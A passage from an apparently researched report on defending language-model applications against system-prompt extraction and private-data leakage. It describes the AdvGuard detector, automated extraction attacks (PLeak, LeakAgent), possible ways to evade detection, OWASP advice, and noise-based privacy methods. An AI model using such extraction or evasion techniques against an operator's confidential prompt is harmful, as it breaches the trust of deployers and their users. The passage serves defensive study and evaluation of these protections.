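2. The software links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if their similarity exceeds a threshold based on 10,000 ordinary queries. Repeated rewordings of one request build up into a large group, while unrelated questions stay separate. A statistical test for outliers picks out groups whose total similarity is unusually high.
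3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups to separate attacks from harmless work, such as repeated edits to one text. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

AdvGuard's second and third stages start only when a group has 30 queries. Many attacks end before then, since most disclosures in the planted-code study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took a single message. Against short attacks, AdvGuard therefore depends on its first stage. In one set of tests, that stage alone caught 95% to 99.7% of adversarial queries, with false alarms on at most 1.2% of ordinary ones. In another set, based on real conversations, it caught 69% of adversarial queries, with false alarms on 2% to 18% of ordinary ones.

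With all three stages, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of adversarial queries, partly because of how Nayan and colleagues ran the attacks. Some attacks search for a good query on the attacker's own model, and the researchers sent every candidate from that search to the protected service. A real attacker could send only the finished query, which would leave the later stages little to detect.

The complete system raised false alarms on 0% to 3.4% of ordinary queries. How serious this is depends on how rare attacks are. In one test, a tenth of the queries were adversarial, and AdvGuard caught 98% of them with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false. If one query in 1,000 were adversarial, about 97% would be. (Several of the paper's combined accuracy scores are higher than its own detection and false-alarm rates allow for the stated mix of queries.)

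Nayan and colleagues also compared AdvGuard with other defences against two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent. Both could adapt to the model's replies and to AdvGuard's denials. The table gives averages over four small models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5.

| Defence | Whole prompt in the reply: PLeak | LeakAgent | Embedding similarity: PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 91.8% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
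| Instructions around the user's message | 66.0% | 71.3% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| AdvGuard | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

PromptKeeper leaked the least on average, but the averages for the last three defences are close. AdvGuard's advantage is that it needs no access to the prompt, the replies or the model's weights. It also leaves the answers to the queries it allows unchanged, unlike prompt obfuscation and PromptKeeper.

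The attackers adapted to denials but did not try to evade the detector, for example by wording queries differently enough that it would not link them, or by spreading them over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues argue that such evasion would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they did not test this, and their threat model excludes cooperation between accounts.

### What a refusal reveals

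AdvGuard's refusals reveal nothing new about the prompt, because an attacker with a copy of AdvGuard could work out the decision to block, $D$, from the queries alone:

$$I(P;D\mid \text{queries so far, earlier replies})=0.$$

This also holds for an adaptive attacker. Later queries may depend on earlier replies, but the attacker already has those replies. A refusal does reveal something about the detector, which can help the attacker find a wording that the detector allows.

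The guarantee requires that the detector's settings don't depend on the prompt. If an operator tuned the similarity threshold to one application's traffic, an attacker could get hints about what the application does from which queries are blocked. LeakGauge, the detector that uses the model's token probabilities, also lacks the guarantee because the model computes those probabilities with the system prompt in its context. A refusal triggered by the response can likewise reveal the prompt, because the response also depends on it.

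Query screening reduces the mutual information leaked by a blocked query to zero but does not change the amount leaked by a query that passes. It therefore lowers the worst-case leakage per query only to that of the most revealing query the attacker can get past the detector.

### Information left after disclosure stops

When a protective instruction makes the model itself refuse questions, which questions it refuses can depend on the contents of the prompt. Suppose a shop's system prompt names one of eight equally likely future products and tells the chatbot not to discuss it. Asked about any of the other seven, the chatbot says the shop has no such plans, but it declines to comment on the real one. A single question leaks 0.54 bits on average, and seven questions are always enough to reveal all 3 bits. The chatbot has followed its instruction, and a test for recited text would find no leak.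 To prevent the leak, the chatbot would have to give the same reply about all eight products.

A defence that keeps ordinary answers the same also preserves their mutual information with the prompt, as obfuscation does. AREA's third training goal aims to keep the token probabilities of ordinary answers the same, and the utility requirement in *PSM* similarly preserves their general meaning. Either defence should therefore do little to hinder an attacker who reconstructs prompts from ordinary answers.

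None of the studies of these defences measured this leakage. The tests of AREA and the optimised suffix used ordinary queries only to check answer quality, and the AdvGuard tests used them only to count false alarms.

A stronger instruction could increase leakage. Fairoze and colleagues found that more emphatic wording increased leakage of planted numbers on two of the three models they compared. The explicit rules that Sahu and colleagues tested are longer and stricter than the notices they replaced, so they might also increase leakage of a planted key.

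## Defences with a provable bound on leakage

A secret that never enters the model's context, and doesn't affect anything that does, can't leak through the model's replies. The mutual information between the secret and the replies is zero for any model, any adversarial query and any number of tries.

### Moving secrets into ordinary software

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* bases its advice on this principle. It tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Keys, passwords and lists of user permissions belong in systems that the model can't read directly. Deterministic, auditable software should enforce permissions, and an independent system should check the model's output. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the privileges its task requires.

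One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the model enforces the limit, an attacker who learns the rule can look for a way to make the model ignore it. If the payment system checks every transaction, knowing the limit is of little use. OWASP therefore sees the real risk in what developers delegate to the model, not in the disclosure of the prompt.

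An API key is the easiest secret to move out of the prompt. The travel planner that leaked its mapping key could have called a separate program to get a route. The program would add the key, send the request and return only the route. The route doesn't depend on the key's value, so the model's replies would reveal nothing about the key. The program must also keep the key out of any error message it passes back to the model.

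Access rules and refund limits can also move from the prompt to the server, which can check a customer's account before it gives a record to the model. Moving a refund limit stops an attacker from overriding it but doesn't hide it, because approvals and refusals still depend on it.

The instructions themselves have to stay in the prompt, because a model can't adopt a persona, follow a sequence of steps or imitate a style without reading a description of it. OWASP accepts that attackers will almost certainly work out many of these instructions just by using the application.

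The software around the model can also leak a prompt. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes such a flaw in a web interface for language models. When an ordinary user logged in, the application requested a list of available models, and the response included the system prompts that administrators had written, so the user could obtain them without querying a model.

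### Noise scaled to disagreement

When the model does need the private information, adding noise to its output can limit the leak. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani protect a private collection of training texts with PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, a framework that sets the amount of noise from a limit on mutual information.

They assigned each of 2,064 texts to 64 of 128 overlapping collections, and trained a version of GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, on each collection. The software picks one version at random as the real one. The secret $S$ is which version it picked. To produce each token, the software takes these steps:

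1. The original public model selects the 200 likeliest tokens.
2. Each of the 128 versions votes for one of them.
3. The software measures how much the votes disagree, giving more weight to versions that an attacker would by now consider more likely to be the real one.
4. It adds noise, scaled to the disagreement, to the real version's vote and outputs the token with the highest result.
5. It updates the probability that each version is the real one.

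Suppose the votes split between two tokens, with a weighted share $\pi$ for the first. If $b$ is the permitted leak per token, in nats, the method sets the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2=\pi(1-\pi)/b$. The variance of the vote itself is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, and the standard limit for Gaussian noise gives

$$\text{leak}\le\frac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2\pi(1-\pi)}{\sigma^2}\right)\le\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\sigma^2}=b.$$

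If all the versions agree, the vote reveals nothing about which one is real, and the software adds no noise.

For an output $Y$ of $T$ tokens, the leaks add up to at most

$$I(S;Y)\le bT.$$

The bound covers attackers who choose each message based on earlier replies, because the software adjusts the noise after every token to match what the attacker could have learned.

The strictest budget tested was $b=2^{-32}$, or about $2.3\times10^{-10}$ nats per token. A million tokens then leak at most 0.00023 nats. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular text was in the real version's collection. The odds are even beforehand, because each text is in exactly half of the collections. Pinsker's inequality limits the attacker's success rate to

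$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}=0.5+\sqrt{\frac{0.00023}{2}}\approx 51.08\%.$$

The actual leak is probably smaller still. In sessions of up to 4,096 tokens with looser budgets, the measured leak was about 17% of the permitted amount.

### What the noise costs

With an even split and $b=2^{-32}$, the noise has a standard deviation of 32,768, while a vote has a size of 1. The software therefore chooses almost at random among the tokens that received any vote.

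This reduced GPT-2-small's accuracy surprisingly little. The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, and a version trained on the whole collection 43.9% of the time. The private system reached 42.4%, keeping 74% of the gain from training. Most of the loss came from training each version on only half of the texts, and the noise lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

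One reason is that all 128 versions agreed at 83% of positions. Another is that the majority vote was often wrong when the versions disagreed. In a test with random sampling, 70% of the disagreements included no vote for the correct token, and in the rest the majority was right only 52% of the time.

Noise reduces accuracy more when the majority is usually right. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) describes the classification method that Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended to text. On film reviews, its accuracy fell from 85% without noise to 69% at the same budget of $2^{-32}$. A chatbot's decisions under a clear rule are more like this case than like GPT-2's guesses about the next word.

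The private system also took about five times as long per token as a single model, even with all 128 versions running together on one H100 processor.

### A planted token that still appeared

The bound limits what an attacker can infer about the collection, but it doesn't stop private text from appearing. To test this, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted strings in the collections. Repeating a string up to 64 times didn't lead any version to vote for the planted token. They therefore forced the 64 versions whose collections contained the string to vote for its next token whenever the text reached a set trigger.

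Without noise, the planted token appeared when the real version's collection contained the string and almost never otherwise, so one reply revealed whether the string was there. At $b=2^{-16}$, the token still appeared in about half of the trials whether or not the collection contained the string, so the output no longer revealed anything about the collection.

Each trial produced only one token. If 64 versions kept voting for a 12-token string, the noise would reduce the chance of outputting all twelve tokens to about one in 4,000. If all 128 versions voted for the string, the software would add no noise and output it every time.

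### Why the bound doesn't cover a system prompt

That last case is the normal one for a system prompt. Suppose a developer gave all 128 versions the same prompt and an attacker asked for it. If every version output the prompt, the votes would agree on every token and the attacker would receive the whole text. The bound would still hold, because the output would reveal nothing about which version is real.

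Protecting a prompt this way would require the versions to differ in their prompts instead of their training data. The developer could write 16 prompts with different refund limits, run the model with each, and let the 16 copies vote on every token. The secret would be which limit is real, and $bT$ would cap how much the replies reveal about it. No published study seems to have tested such a system.

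The defence would make the chatbot less reliable in ordinary use. If a customer asks for a forty-dollar refund and half of the prompts allow it, a strict budget would make the chatbot approve or refuse at random. The defence would also add no noise to wording that all 16 prompts share. To hide the chatbot's purpose, the developer would have to include prompts for unrelated tasks, and the output would then randomly mix the responses of a shop assistant, a travel planner and a maths tutor.

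A better algorithm can't avoid this loss. As with obfuscated prompts, a chatbot whose decisions reveal a rule can hide the rule only by often making the wrong decision. If yes and no are equally likely under the rule, a chatbot that leaks at most 0.01 bits per decision can follow the rule at most 56% of the time.

Noise would do less damage if the alternative prompts differed only in an unused API key. Answers to ordinary questions would mostly agree across the prompts, and an attempt to extract the key would return a jumble of different keys. But the developer could delete an unused key, and ordinary software can hold a key that the application needs.

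### Differential privacy for examples in a prompt

Some prompts include examples of a task with their answers, such as past customer messages and the department that handled each one. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples may contain private data, and differential privacy can limit how much any one of them affects the output. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

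$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in A]+\delta$$

for every set of outputs $A$ and every pair of datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, an attacker who starts with even odds between two possible records can guess the right one at most 73% of the time.

Differential privacy is more demanding than PAC privacy because it has to hold for every pair of datasets, while PAC privacy assumes a probability for each possible secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their system with PMixED, a differentially private method for generating text, with both set to limit an attacker to 73% success at guessing whether a text was in the collection. Their system kept 98% of the gain achieved by its noise-free version. PMixED kept at most 56%, and no more than 3% when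 the privacy budget had to last for a million queries. They ran their own copy of PMixED with fewer models than its developers had used, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Report-noisy-max, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one tested method for in-context learning. It splits the examples into separate groups and asks the model the same question once with each group. Each answer counts as a vote, and the method adds random noise to the vote totals before returning the answer with the highest total. Each private example can change only one vote, so a moderate amount of noise can hide its effect.

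### The ContextLeak audit

A proven bound may be looser than necessary, and software may fail to implement the defence correctly. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the leakage directly in *ContextLeak*. In half of the runs, they replaced one private example with a string of 64 random characters. In every run, they sent a query designed to produce a different answer when the string was present. An auditor who knew the string then guessed from the answer whether it was present. An accuracy of 50% means no detectable leak, and 100% means a complete leak.

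The auditor's rates of correct detections (TPR) and false alarms (FPR) also give an estimated minimum for $\varepsilon$:

$$\max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}.$$

For example, 90% detection with 10% false alarms implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.2, apart from sampling error and $\delta$.

The tests used Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4.1, with 20 examples in ten groups of two. For report-noisy-max, leakage rose with the permitted $\varepsilon$, as the theory predicts. The auditor saw the noisy vote totals, so a user who received only the winning label would learn less.

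In the same test, protective instructions failed completely, and so did a filter in which GPT-5 inspected each answer for private information. The filter stopped queries that asked for the private data, but the attack by Choi and colleagues needed only a change from one label to another. An overlap filter would also miss this attack, because a label contains none of the private text.

With report-noisy-max, loosening the privacy setting raised accuracy quickly until the measured $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.4, after which accuracy levelled off below that of the ordinary model. The gap remained even without noise, because each copy of the model received only two examples instead of 20.

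The team also tested a method for free text that averages the embeddings of the ten answers, adds noise, and returns the closest of ten candidate texts. The model writes those candidates without seeing the private examples, so the choice among them can reveal at most 3.3 bits per reply. For the same reason, the examples can't contribute any wording, and the quality of the replies hardly improved as $\varepsilon$ rose.

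*Private PoEtry* (2026) describes a newer method that combines the model's probabilities for each answer instead of counting votes. The paper reports an average improvement of 30 percentage points over earlier methods on text classification with four examples.

These methods suit a prompt with many interchangeable examples, because the model can do the task without any one of them. The rules in a system prompt aren't interchangeable. If a developer split them into ten groups and gave each group to a separate copy of the model, only one copy would have a refund limit, for example, and the other nine would outvote it.

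### Limiting the effect of marked words

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply differential privacy to marked words within one context, which comes closer to protecting part of a system prompt. They run the model twice for each token, once with the sensitive words and once with placeholders. In the simplest case, with one group of sensitive words, the next token comes from the mixture

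$$\lambda\,p_{\text{with}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{without}}.$$

The software picks the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of $p_{\text{without}}$. At $\lambda=0$, the sensitive words have no effect.

They tested this by having Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrase European Court of Human Rights cases. The attacker knew the rest of the document and chose among five candidates for the hidden words, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table gives the success rate of one of the strongest attacks. Perplexity is measured on the original document, and lower is better.

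| Method | Attacker's success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 63% | 1.03 |
| Sensitive words removed | 28% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 26% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 29% | 1.43 |

DP-Fusion protected the hidden words about as well as deleting them did, but it avoided at most 8% of the increase in perplexity that deletion caused. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive words.

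The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results suggest. The values of $\varepsilon$ ranged from 16 to 66, and even $\varepsilon=16$ would let the odds of a correct guess grow by a factor of nearly nine million. The low success rates therefore apply only to the attacks tested, and a better attack might succeed much more often.

A developer could mark the refund limit in a system prompt in the same way. At the strictest setting, the chatbot would answer almost as if the limit were not in the prompt, and a looser setting would let the limit affect its decisions more. The guarantee would cover only the marked words and would weaken with every reply, because $\varepsilon$ grows with each token the attacker receives.
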